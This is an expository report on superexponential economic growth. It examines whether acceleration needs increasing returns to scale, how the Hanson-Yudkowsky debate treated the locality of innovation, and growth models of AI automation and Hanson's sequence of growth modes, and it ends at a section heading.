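# Superexponential economic growth: whether it needs increasing returns on investment, and what local innovation does to growth transitions

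## The two questions and the terms they need

Economic growth is superexponential when its rate rises over time, so that each doubling of output takes less time than the one before. By the usual estimates, world output grew in roughly this way from antiquity until the 1970s. Economists disagree about the cause and about whether it could happen again. AI forecasters have joined the debate because machines that do research might make growth superexponential again.

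### The doublings of world output

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described the pattern in a blog post, *Hyperbolic growth*. Using economist Brad De Long's estimates of world output, he worked out how long each successive doubling took, starting from the beginning of the Christian era. The last column gives the growth rates implied by his rounded doubling times.

| Length of the doubling (years) | Year it ended | Average growth per year |
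|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1000 | 0.07% |
| 600 | 1570 | 0.12% |
| 200 | 1765 | 0.35% |
| 100 | 1860 | 0.7% |
| 40 | 1900 | 1.7% |
| 40 | 1940 | 1.7% |
| 20 | 1960 | 3.5% |
| 15 | 1975 | 4.7% |
| 20 | 1995 | 3.5% |
| more than 20 | unfinished when he wrote | below 3.5% |

Output grew close to seventy times as fast between 1960 and 1975 as it had in the first millennium. After that, growth stopped accelerating. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), which uses a different data series, finds that output doubled between 2000 and 2019, about the same pace as in the 1940s and 1950s.

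The figures before 1820 in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C* (De Long, 1998) are rough because both of their components, population and output per head, come from population estimates. De Long multiplied the economist Michael Kremer's population figures by output per head, for which he had Angus Maddison's estimates from 1820 onwards. He noticed that between 1820 and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with an average income about $1,165 higher, in 1990 prices. He used that relation to infer average income before 1820 from the rate of population growth.

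In De Long's numbers, world population rose from 170 million to 265 million in the first millennium, a factor of 1.56, and the inferred rise in income accounts for most of the rest of the doubling. He also published a version that holds income constant before 1500. Growth still accelerates in that version, with the first doubling taking about 1,150 years and the second about 460.

Errors in the population figures would do more damage. De Long warned that the close agreement among the various population series does not make them correct. The series are also not very independent. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a review of the long-run datasets, traces Maddison's figures for the years before 1500 largely to a single book by McEvedy and Jones. Ben Garfinkel reviewed the premodern evidence in *Does Economic History Point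 Toward a Singularity?* (2020) and judged most of it "extremely unreliable". Christiano, replying to him, found it plausible that the population estimate for AD 1 is wrong by a factor of two or more. If output in AD 1 was half of De Long's figure, it doubled nearly twice by the year 1000, taking around 500 years each time, which removes the slow start that makes the next doubling look fast.

The modern entries on the list are much better supported. Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he doubts that this continued an older trend.

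Christiano's choice of series also matters, though less. He used De Long's more conservative one. De Long preferred to multiply modern output per head by a further factor of four, "somewhat arbitrarily" in his words, to allow for goods that nobody could buy in 1800. That would add two doublings to the last two centuries and make the acceleration steeper.

### Four kinds of growth

A *growth rate* is the proportional increase of a quantity per unit of time. An economy that produces 100 this year and 103 next year is growing at 3% a year.

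*Exponential growth* is growth at a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes equally long. At 3% a year, output doubles in about 23 years, whether it goes from 100 to 200 or from a million to two million. The absolute yearly increase gets larger, but the growth rate stays the same. This report uses "exponential" only in this sense, not in the everyday sense of anything that rises fast.

*Superexponential growth* is any growth whose rate rises over time. For example, an economy might grow by 1% this year, 1.1% next year, and another 0.1 percentage points faster each year after that. It would take less and less time to double, but its output would still be finite at every date.

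*Hyperbolic growth* is a special and more violent case, in which the rate rises as a power of the economy's size. Write Y for output and g for its growth rate:

g = a × Y^b, with a and b both positive.

If b were zero, the growth rate would be constant and growth exponential. If b is 1, the growth rate doubles each time output doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the last, for example 40 years, then 20, then 10, then 5. Infinitely many such doublings take 80 years in total, at which point the formula gives infinite output. In general, the formula gives infinite output after 1/(b × g) years, where g is today's growth rate. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* gives an estimate of b from De Long's data. In those data, a doubling of the world economy goes with a 2.8- to 3.4-fold increase in the yearly addition to output, whereas under exponential growth the increase would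 be exactly twofold. That puts b between 0.5 and 0.75. With b at 0.5, the formula gives infinite output in 200 years for an economy now growing at 1% a year.

Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) plots the economy's doubling time against the date. Hyperbolic growth appears as a line falling towards zero, which it reaches on the date when output would become infinite. For most of history, the line was on course to reach zero in the early twenty-first century.

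No real economy can reach such a point, so a hyperbolic formula must stop describing the world before the date at which its value becomes infinite. In the best-known example, recounted by Roodman, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve in 1960 to world population since the birth of Jesus. They announced, evidently tongue in cheek, that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

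Growth rates can rise over time without growth being hyperbolic. Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) fits the same history with a few long periods of roughly constant growth, called *growth modes*. A *growth transition* is a shift of the whole economy to a much higher growth rate.

### What "returns" can mean

People discussing accelerating growth often claim that it requires "non-linear returns" on investment. They use the phrase to mean at least three different things, and much disagreement comes from switching between these meanings.

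One kind of return is what an extra unit of a single input adds to output while the other inputs stay fixed. For example, if a workshop's daily output of coats is the square root of the product of its machines and workers, 100 machines and 100 workers make 100 coats a day. With 200 machines and the same 100 workers, it makes about 141. The second hundred machines add only about 41 coats, fewer than the first hundred, so the return on machines is *diminishing*.

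*Returns to scale* describe how output changes when all the inputs in a stated set grow by the same proportion. Doubling both the machines and the workers in the same workshop raises its output from 100 coats to 200, so its returns to scale are *constant*, even though its return on machines alone is diminishing. If output rose to more than 200 coats, returns to scale would be *increasing*. The result depends on which inputs are in the set. If the workshop also needs floor space and cannot get any more, doubling only the machines and the workers will yield fewer than 200 coats.

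The inputs that matter most for questions of growth are the *accumulable inputs*, those whose stock people can increase by reinvesting output. Machines are a clear example, while land is mostly not accumulable, at least once people have settled the good land. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, treats labour, capital and technology as all accumulable over the last 10,000 years, because higher output raised the stock of each. For most of that time, more food meant more people. In rich countries, families now have fewer children as they grow wealthier, so labour is no longer accumulable there.

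The rate of return, in the financial sense, is the percentage that a given sum earns in a year. It can change over time without any change in returns to scale. Suppose a savings account pays 2% a year for a decade and 4% a year for the next. In either decade, twice the deposit earns twice the interest, so returns to scale are constant. The balance still grows superexponentially across the two decades because the rate rose. In an economy, such a rise needs an explanation. The rate might rise because the economy has become larger, which would mean increasing returns to scale, or for some reason that has little to do with size.

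### Ideas and where their gains go

Economists call ideas *non-rival* because one person can use an idea without preventing others from using it at the same time. Any number of farmers can rotate crops at once, but two farmers cannot plough separate fields with the same ox on the same morning. Access to an idea can still be limited, since an owner may keep it secret or patent it, and outsiders may lack the skills or equipment to apply it.

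*Diffusion* is the spread of techniques to others, by trade, copying, migration or theft. *Locality* is the degree to which an innovation's gains, and the further innovations built on it, stay with the group that made it. Suppose one of a hundred equal villages finds a way to raise its harvest by 10%. If the method never leaves, that village is 10% ahead of its neighbours and the total harvest rises by 0.1%. If every village copies it by the next season, the total rises by 10% and the inventors have no lead. Most real cases fall somewhere between. Whether the further innovations stay local may matter more than whether the first gains do, because a village that keeps its method and uses the extra food to support people who look for the next one can add to its lead every year.

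Locality is also distinct from where inventors live. A single city might hold most of the world's inventors while its inventions reach everyone within a few years.

### The questions, and the debate in which they met

This report addresses two questions. Can growth accelerate only if the accumulable inputs have increasing returns to scale, or can it also accelerate through a succession of activities that each have constant returns? If the innovation behind an acceleration stays in one place, does that affect overall growth or who ends up with the gains?

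Answering one question does not settle the other. Growth could speed up everywhere at once and leave nobody ahead. A nation or firm with a well-kept secret could also steadily outgrow its rivals while its own growth stayed exponential.

Hanson debated both questions with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they then shared. Hanson dates the debate from June to December 2008. The posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. The book opens with a post of 12 November 2008 in which Hanson imagined a company called UberTool. It owns a set of tools that are good for improving one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most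 industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Both questions need a favourable answer for it to work, because the tools must keep improving one another without diminishing returns and the improvements must not leak.

On 3 December Yudkowsky argued that AIs of different designs would find it hard to trade improvements, so the gains and "the compound interest earned on those improvements" would probably stay local. He also expected superexponential progress once computers were doing the research on computers, though he granted that growth is smoothly exponential over any period in which the interest rate is steady. Hanson replied the next day that the strongest evidence that acceleration can last is human history, in which it came in three sudden jumps. He expected another jump to be worldwide unless the barriers to sharing information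 turned out to resemble the one between humans and chimpanzees. On 10 December he added that economies are full of loops in which one kind of growth speeds up another, and that these loops together usually produce plain exponential growth.

Hanson and Yudkowsky met in person on 29 June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street, to debate whether the first movers in an "intelligence explosion" would control a larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had of theirs. Kaj Sotala, in his summary included in the book, reports that Hanson saw locality as the point of greatest disagreement. Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report, which closes the volume, concentrates instead on "returns on cognitive reinvestment": how much a mind can improve itself further by using the abilities it has already improved. He compares this to a nuclear pile, where the "return on investment"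 is the number of new neutrons per neutron. If that return stays fixed at a little above one, the number of neutrons grows exponentially, and the return itself would have to rise for the growth to be superexponential.

Forecasters care about the first question because the size of AI's economic effect depends on it. Davidson defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, at which output doubles in under three years. The full version of his study, Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, explains that he was checking a forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. She had defined transformative AI as AI that drives world output to grow by 20–30% a year, and had put its probability at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. If economics gave strong grounds to expect growth of 3% a year until 2100, her probabilities would be too high, but Davidson found no such grounds.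 Christiano suggests that anyone who wants to predict when an ambitious technology will arrive should mainly estimate when the world economy will be doubling every few years. He calls this extrapolation speculative, but thinks it less so than extending the last forty years of slowing growth indefinitely.

The second question matters for who would hold power after an acceleration in growth. Hanson considered firms competing to build the next lawnmower or mobile phone, and listed factors that let the best firm finish far ahead of the rest, such as unequal resources or a design that depends on a few crucial choices. Leaked information and shared standards keep competitors closer together. He argued that the further ahead one competitor can get, the more reason everybody else has to worry about what it wants.

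## When reinvestment makes growth accelerate

Suppose a village owns nothing but a herd of cattle, and the herd grows only by breeding. Write y for the size of the herd and y' for the number of animals it gains in a year. If the gain depends on nothing except the size of the herd, then

y' = f(y)

for some rule f. The growth rate is the yearly gain divided by the size of the herd, f(y)/y. If a herd twice as large gains twice as many animals, the growth rate stays where it was. It rises only if a herd twice as large gains more than twice as many. So a single stock that reinvests in itself under an unchanging rule can accelerate only if its returns are increasing.

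### Four rules for one stock

A convenient family of rules is

y' = 0.03 × y^(1 + e), starting from y = 1.

The growth rate is then 0.03 × y^e. Every stock in the family starts growing at 3% a year, and e determines how that rate changes afterwards. (This e replaces the b in the earlier hyperbolic formula; b has a different meaning below.) The table shows three members of the family and one rule from outside it, where ln is the natural logarithm.

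| Rule for y' | First doubling (years) | Second | Third | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 × y^0.5 (e = −0.5) | 27.6 | 39.1 | 55.2 | ever slower growth |
| 0.03 × y (e = 0) | 23.1 | 23.1 | 23.1 | steady growth |
| 0.03 × y × (1 + ln y) | 17.6 | 11.4 | 8.5 | ever faster, always finite |
| 0.03 × y² (e = 1) | 16.7 | 8.3 | 4.2 | infinite at year 33.3 |

If e is −0.5, perhaps because the herd is running short of pasture, the herd still grows without limit, but each doubling takes about 41% longer than the one before. If e is 1, growth is hyperbolic and each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in the earlier example.

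Under the logarithmic rule, the growth rate rises by about two percentage points with every doubling, so growth accelerates forever. But the doublings do not shorten fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. For large n, the nth doubling takes roughly 33/n years, and the sum of these times grows without limit. After a century the stock is about 190 million times its original size and growing at 60% a year, but it is still finite, as it is at every later date.

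Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a general test for distinguishing the two kinds of acceleration. Each small gain in y takes a time equal to the gain divided by f(y). If the sum of these times from today's y to infinity is finite, the formula diverges at a finite date. Economists usually let f be a power of y, and every power that makes growth accelerate also makes it diverge in finite time. Ord attributes this to the choice of formula. He thinks a rule like y × ln y, which accelerates without diverging in finite time, could hold if, for example, each researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers.

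Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but stays finite at every date. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Their example of Type I is an economy in which machines perform every task in production and technology improves at a steady rate for reasons outside the model. Output is proportional to the stock of machines, so returns to machines are constant, yet the growth rate rises exponentially. This does not contradict the one-stock condition, because that condition assumes a fixed relation between the stock and its growth, and here better technology changes the relation every year.

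When feedback comes in separate rounds, a quantity can reach infinity by a finite date only if the rounds also shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. A herd cannot breed in less than a gestation period, and an AI system takes time to design and train its successor. Ord shows that if every round takes at least some minimum time, the quantity stays finite however large the gains, because only finitely many rounds fit in before any date and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be superexponential.

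Shortening the rounds can be enough to make growth accelerate. Ord describes a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which machines do the research that doubles computing speed. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and computing speed in the formula becomes infinite after four years. Each round only doubles computing speed, but because the rounds get shorter, the gain per year rises more than in proportion to computing speed, so this is still a case of increasing returns. Ord expects that real rounds would reach a minimum length. If each round still multiplied capability by the same factor, growth would then become exponential, at a faster rate than at the start.

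*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) applies the one-stock rule to AI that does all the research on AI. It sets aside bottlenecks in computing power and data and writes the growth rate of software quality A as a constant times A^(λ − β), where λ measures how much faster research goes with more researchers and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Growth accelerates only if λ is larger than β, which is the condition that e be positive.

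### Two stocks with diminishing returns

Real economies have several stocks, and each of them may have diminishing returns while the whole does not. Let Y be output, K the stock of physical capital, and A the level of technology, measured so that doubling A doubles what a given stock of capital produces:

Y = A × K^b.

If b is less than 1, capital alone has diminishing returns. With b at 0.68, for example, doubling the capital raises output by 60%.

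Technology, A, comes from research. Let R be all the research ever paid for. The *research returns*, r, are the number of times A doubles when R doubles once, so A is proportional to R^r. With r at 0.32, doubling R improves technology by 25%, so research alone also has diminishing returns.

Now suppose people always put one fixed share of output into capital and another into research, and ignore wear and tear. Both stocks grow by a constant fraction of the same output, so in time they grow in step. Both are then proportional to a single quantity, the total reinvested so far, which we can call X. Output is proportional to X^b × X^r, and since X grows by a fixed share of output,

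X' = c × X^(b + r),

where c is a constant. This is the one-stock rule again, with b + r in place of 1 + e. Growth explodes if b + r is greater than 1, is steady if b + r equals 1, and slows if it is less.

In the example, doubling capital multiplies output by 1.60 and doubling research multiplies it by 1.25. Doubling both multiplies output by exactly 2, so 0.68 and 0.32 are exactly at the threshold. Because the two stocks multiply, each offsets the other's diminishing returns. Better technology makes every machine more productive, and the extra output funds more capital and research.

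Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, find the same threshold in a more general model, where doubling the number of researchers may not double the pace of research because some of them duplicate each other's work. They use a value of 0.32 for r, from a 2020 study of American research productivity by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, so b must exceed 0.68.

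In the present economy b is far below that, because K covers only what people can build, and they cannot build workers. Erdil and Besiroglu give labour an exponent of 0.7, which leaves 0.3 for capital and makes b + r only 0.62. This fits Davidson's explanation that growth stopped accelerating once higher output no longer led to more people.

AI could change the sum b + r. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes "artificial labour" as an input that does people's work but that its owners can accumulate like capital. If it could replace human workers everywhere, and no other input were fixed, doubling all the machines would double output. Then b would be 1 and b + r would be 1.32.

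Growth does not become fast as soon as an economy crosses the threshold, and how long it takes depends heavily on the growth rate when the feedback begins. With b + r at 1.32 and reinvested stocks growing at 3% a year, each doubling of the stocks takes only 20% less time than the last, and growth needs about 94 years to become ten times as fast. If the economy starts at 30% a year instead, growth becomes infinite in the formula after about ten years. At this value of b + r, the growth rate of output rises by about 18% with each doubling of output, compared with 40–70% in the De Long data that AI Impacts analysed.

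Other models have the same kind of condition. Aghion and colleagues let machines take over only some of the tasks in production and in research. In the terms used here, their condition is again b + r > 1, and automating half the tasks in each can be enough. In a later note beside the published proof, Jones says its last step is wrong and credits the economist Philip Trammell with a correct one. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), the second stock is data, which has diminishing returns but never wears out. Combined with accumulating capital, it also produces infinite output at a finite date. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to many research sectors that feed one another.

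If people reinvest only in research, b is zero and r has to exceed 1 by itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that in AI research, when r is below 1, each round of progress provides less than the next round requires.

The sum b + r is meaningful only if technology has a unit. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system, but exponentially in playing strength, because an Elo rating is the logarithm of that strength. The growth rate of the same progress can therefore look steady when measured in playing strength but slowing when measured in Elo. Growth models avoid the problem by measuring technology through its effect on output, but measures of AI ability have no such natural unit.

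The sum also assumes that more of one stock can make up for less of another. Erdil and Besiroglu work out the worst case, in which technology and capital are useful only in fixed proportions. Even with b at 1, r would then have to exceed one half to guarantee an explosion, and 0.32 is too low.

### A faster steady rate without increasing returns

Erdil and Besiroglu's second model drops increasing returns altogether. Technology stands still, and doubling both workers and capital exactly doubles output. The one change from an ordinary economy is that output can now buy workers, in the form of AI systems. Once the economy has adjusted, it grows at a constant yearly rate of about

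g = 1,262 × s / c^0.7,

where s is the share of output that people save and c is the cost in dollars of a system that does one person's work. The cheaper the worker, the more of them a year's savings can buy.

To estimate c, they assumed that such a system would need as much computation as a human brain, for which they used the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 operations a second. At the hardware prices they used, that much computation cost about $15,000. If 20% of output is saved, the formula gives growth of 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the cost rises to $150,000 and growth falls to only 6%. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, so they expected falling prices to close a gap of that size in time. But they left out both wear and tear and the cost of robot bodies. If equipment loses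 30% of its value a year, reaching the threshold requires saving about 40% of output.

Slow construction would reduce the rate further. In an appendix, they let investment respond to savings with a lag. When the lag is about as long as the economy's natural growth time, which is a little over three years at 30% annual growth, the growth rate falls to about 62% of its original value. They consider this reduction small compared with their other uncertainties, but it would lower 30% growth to about 19%. That is well below their own definition of explosive growth, though several times faster than growth today.

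The constancy of g matters more than its size to the question of whether acceleration needs increasing returns. The growth rate rises from a few percent to g and then stays there, so growth is superexponential during the change and exponential afterwards. This happens without increasing returns, because output can now buy an input that previously had to grow at its own slow pace. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek list such a permanent increase in the growth rate separately from continuous acceleration, and give the Industrial Revolution as an example of a permanent increase.

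Erdil and Besiroglu also describe a one-off gain that needs no lasting change in the growth rate. Suppose machines take over 90% of tasks at negligible cost and people move to the remaining 10%. If the tasks are moderately hard to substitute for one another, output rises a hundredfold. That is growth of 58% a year if spread over ten years, or 12% a year over forty. But the calculation assumes practically unlimited machine input on automated tasks, and Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

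### Will research keep making up the difference?

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, objects in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) that these results follow too easily from the models. In the simplest model, output is a power of capital alone. If the exponent is slightly below 1, growth slows toward zero, and if it is slightly above 1, output accelerates toward infinity. Economists call this sensitivity a knife edge, and the Foundation sees no reason to trust a forecast that depends on it.

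That is a fair complaint against models that require the exponent to equal exactly 1, as Erdil and Besiroglu's second model does for steady growth to last forever. It is a weaker objection to explosive growth, which requires only that b + r exceed 1. With r at 0.32, any value of b between 0.68 and 1 is enough.

The Foundation's doubts about r itself are harder to dismiss. It cites Bloom and colleagues' finding that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. Erdil and Besiroglu's r already accounts for this because it comes from the same study. Research effort that doubles every 13 years grows by about 5.5% a year, and multiplying that by 0.32 gives technological progress of about 1.7% a year.

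But the Foundation also expects r to drift towards zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough. At r = 0 the threshold for b is 1, and any fixed input would then stop the acceleration. The American data don't rule this out. They describe human researchers over several decades, and the forecast applies them to machine researchers far beyond the range of the data. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that future returns could be lower than present estimates, but they put the chance that difficult research would block explosive growth at only 1–10%, largely because their second model does not need research.

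The Foundation supports its view that returns will run out by citing Qatar, where a nearly unlimited supply of guest workers makes one more worker worth very little. This example shows diminishing returns to labour when other inputs do not keep pace. It provides little evidence about research, and the condition b + r > 1 concerns an economy that adds machines, buildings and workers together. A separate dispute is whether an economy could add them all quickly enough. Erdil and Besiroglu point to China, which sustained growth of around 10% a year and reached about 15% in single years. The Foundation replies that China was catching up from a much lower base, which is easier than expanding at the technological frontier.

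The Foundation also doubts that increasing returns in one business add up to increasing returns for the economy. A pizzeria may get more efficient as it grows, but people eventually have enough pizza and want hamburgers, and a better way of making pizza may not help make hamburgers. In newer growth models, the variety of products grows with the economy and spreads research more thinly, which can remove the advantage of size. If that is right, r for the whole economy is lower than r for any one product. This weakens the estimate of 0.32 less than it might seem to, because that estimate is for the whole American economy.

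Its last objection is that output needs buyers, and people have limited time to consume. On this view, if owners spent all their income on more machines, production would outrun demand and profits would collapse. The second model does not require owners to reinvest everything, since at a savings rate of 20%, 80% of output still goes to consumption. But each person would have to consume far more, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this may be harder to achieve than increasing the number of people while each consumes as much as before. They add that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would need no new technology and would still increase output enormously.

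The Foundation forecasts a temporary, possibly dramatic speed-up, followed by a higher steady growth rate. It considers sustained growth of 30% a year very hard to imagine. The shape of this forecast is closer to Erdil and Besiroglu's second model than to their first. The Foundation also cites the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year, rather than a constant percentage, with only one break in the American record in 130 years, around 1930. In the one-stock rule this corresponds to e = −1, where every doubling takes twice as long as the last. On that view, even the higher growth rate would eventually fall.

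### Land, energy and other fixed inputs

Nobody can build more land in any quantity. Write T for a fixed input such as land, and suppose that doubling it along with everything people can build would double output:

Y = A × K^b × T^(1 − b).

The exponent of the fixed input is 1 − b, so the condition b + r > 1 means that r must be larger than the fixed input's exponent. If r is 0.32, growth still accelerates when land has an exponent of 0.1, but not when land, energy and everything else that people cannot multiply have a combined exponent of 0.4. At that value of r, b must be above 0.68. Erdil and Besiroglu think b would be well above 0.68 at first, because the combined returns to labour and capital appear to be well above it today.

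The formula keeps T's exponent constant however scarce land becomes, but the exponent might rise, because an essential input that is hard to replace matters more as everything else becomes plentiful. Aghion and colleagues argue more generally that growth ends up depending on what is essential but hard to improve. Computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, but economic growth has not accelerated. Power stations have improved only modestly over the same period, and thermodynamics limits how much better they can get. If a few essential tasks remain hard to improve, even unlimited progress at all the others produces only a finite gain.

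Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that output could grow about a hundredfold before reaching limits on land and energy, even if each unit of output needed as much of both as it does now. They note that cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and that the sunlight reaching the planet carries roughly a thousand times the energy people use. At 30% a year, a hundredfold increase takes less than 18 years. These limits therefore leave time for a burst of explosive growth, but not a long one unless technology reduces the land and energy that each unit of output needs.

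Some other bottleneck might appear sooner. World growth has become about thirty times faster since the agricultural era, and during that time one important input, population, stopped responding to output. Erdil and Besiroglu use that single case to derive a rough 40% chance that a new obstacle would arise before growth became another ten times faster. They settled on a lower range, 10% to 33%, because known resources leave so much room for growth and because cheap machine labour could speed up growth for a while even after the feedback through research had stalled.

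## How growth can accelerate while each activity has constant returns

If a herd breeds by an unchanging rule, its growth can accelerate only if returns are increasing. This assumes one stock, one rule and a fixed rate of reinvestment, but real economies contain many activities that grow at different speeds. They also take up new activities and sometimes reinvest a larger share of what they produce. Any of these differences can make growth accelerate while each activity has constant returns. In some versions, though, there are still increasing returns in the links between activities, where they are easy to overlook.

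### A fast activity in a slow economy

Suppose an economy produces 100 units. An old activity makes 99 of them and grows by 0.1% a year, and a new activity makes the other one and grows by 3% a year. Both rates are constant, and neither activity affects the other. The figures are illustrative, and growth compounds continuously.

| Year | Old activity | New activity | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
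| 0 | 99.0 | 1.0 | 0.13% |
| 100 | 109.4 | 20.1 | 0.55% |
| 150 | 115.0 | 90.0 | 1.37% |
| 200 | 120.9 | 403.4 | 2.33% |
| 300 | 133.6 | 8,103 | 2.95% |

The total grows at the average of the two rates, weighted by the size of each activity. As the new activity takes up more of the economy, this average rises towards 3% but can never exceed it.

Any total whose parts grow at different rates accelerates in this way. Its growth rate rises at a rate equal to the variance of the parts' growth rates, again weighted by size. In this example the variance peaks in year 158, when the two activities are the same size and the total's growth rate is rising by about 0.2 percentage points a decade.

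The example has no increasing returns, because doubling both activities doubles both yearly gains. Growth accelerates because the composition of the economy changes, not because it gets larger. In year 150 the economy produces 205 units and grows at 1.37% a year, while an equally large economy with only the old activity would still grow at 0.1%.

In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, one commenter explained how farming could have raised growth abruptly by treating total food as the sum of "food we make" and "food we find". The amount people find hardly grows, so total food grows faster once the amount they make is a substantial share of it. The commenter thought AI might work similarly. If an automated part of the economy doubles every year or two, it adds about five percentage points to yearly growth by the time it makes up a tenth of the economy, and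 about ten points one or two years later.

The acceleration in these examples depends on adding the activities' outputs together. Suppose instead that final production needs both inputs, so that x units of the old input and y of the new one yield 1/(1/x + 1/y) units of output. The scarcer input then has more effect on output growth. With the same starting amounts and growth rates as before, output initially grows at 2.97% a year, because the fast-growing input is scarcer. By year 200 the slow-growing input is scarcer, and growth has fallen to 0.77%. Doubling both inputs still doubles output, so constant returns are compatible with slowing growth as well as with acceleration.

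Aghion and colleagues described a bottleneck of this kind when they compared computers with power stations. Hanson (1998) pointed to another in *Is a singularity just around the corner*: computers were getting cheaper much faster than anyone could train professionals who understood both computers and the work they would be used for.

In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, he again argued that an innovation that improves only one small sector can't cause a large jump in growth. Manufacturing, for instance, was less than 10% of American output. Wages were about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so he looked to machines that could replace human labour as a possible cause.

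### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

Hanson's paper on growth modes, revised in 2000, gives the most developed account of history as a succession of steady growth rates. Hanson started from De Long's estimates of world output but replaced the oldest population figures with two newer ones: about ten thousand people two million years ago, and half a million around 750,000 BC. This gave him 54 data points. He measured output by the number of people it could support at subsistence.

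Hanson first fitted a sum of four exponentials, the same kind of mixture as in the example above, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Three of the terms looked like hunting, farming and industry. The 58-year term matched no obvious way of life, and he concluded that the fit needed it only because the change from farming to industry had been more gradual than a sum of two exponentials allows.

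He therefore replaced addition with a more flexible formula, which economists call a constant-elasticity-of-substitution, or CES, combination:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

If a is 1, this is ordinary addition. A larger a makes the change from the slow term to the fast one more sudden. The formula has constant returns to scale for any a, since doubling x and y doubles C. Hanson needed only three modes with this formula. The multiples in the table follow from his fitted doubling times and numbers of doublings.

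| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Growth of output | Speed relative to the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 480-fold | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 190-fold | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | over 580-fold by 2000 | about 140 times |

Hanson says each mode multiplied output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. Both versions fit his data with average errors below 2%, though economists dispute whether explaining history requires separate modes.

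The fitted value of a is 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson explains the difference by saying that farming displaced hunting because the two competed for land and labour, while better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming. By the formula, the growth rate took about 2,400 years to go from 10% to 90% of the way from the hunting rate to the farming rate, about 1% of the hunting economy's doubling time. The same part of the change to industry takes about 430 years, nearly half of the farming economy's doubling time.

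The evidence that the farming transition was sudden is weak, because only two of the data points are older than 10,000 BC. Hanson later expected both transitions to be equally smooth, writing in the blog post *Testing My Growth Model* that growth would have risen gradually from about 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed 5,000 years ago. If a had been 0.094 for farming too, the middle part of that transition would have lasted about 60,000 years. He was encouraged that archaeologists were finding stone-tipped spears and settled villages much earlier than they had expected, because his model doesn't allow for a separate revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago.

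The industrial part of the fit implies faster growth than was later measured. If the industrial mode drew level with the old one in 2020, growth that year should have been halfway between the farming rate and 11% a year, at about 5.5%, and still rising. Roodman found that output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is only about 3.7% a year. Part of the gap arises because Hanson used De Long's preferred series, whose allowance for new goods adds an average of about 0.7 percentage points a year over the last two centuries. That accounts for less than half of the gap, so the six-year doubling time is probably too short.

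Hanson had run a similar test by fitting both models only to the data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials forecast a 35-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold rise. The CES version, which he preferred, forecast only a 22-fold rise, because it put the transition to industry forty years too late. He concluded that his estimates of growth rates were more reliable than his estimates of transition dates.

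To forecast the next mode, he assumed it would differ from industry by about as much as earlier modes had differed from their predecessors. In the CES version, this gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. If such a mode first became noticeable in 2041, the economy would grow by a larger factor in the following six years than it had in the previous two million. The timing is much less certain. When he estimated the date of the next transition from how far output rose in each earlier mode, he got 1976 or 1996, both already past when he wrote. Other ways of counting gave dates between 2067 and 2120.

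The forecast speed also varied between versions. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a message from June 1998, forecast a doubling time between one month and four years. By December 2000 the forecast was days, and in the IEEE Spectrum article it was a week to a month. There are only two transitions between human economies to generalise from, so a small change in the fit changes the forecast a lot.

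### What sets off each step

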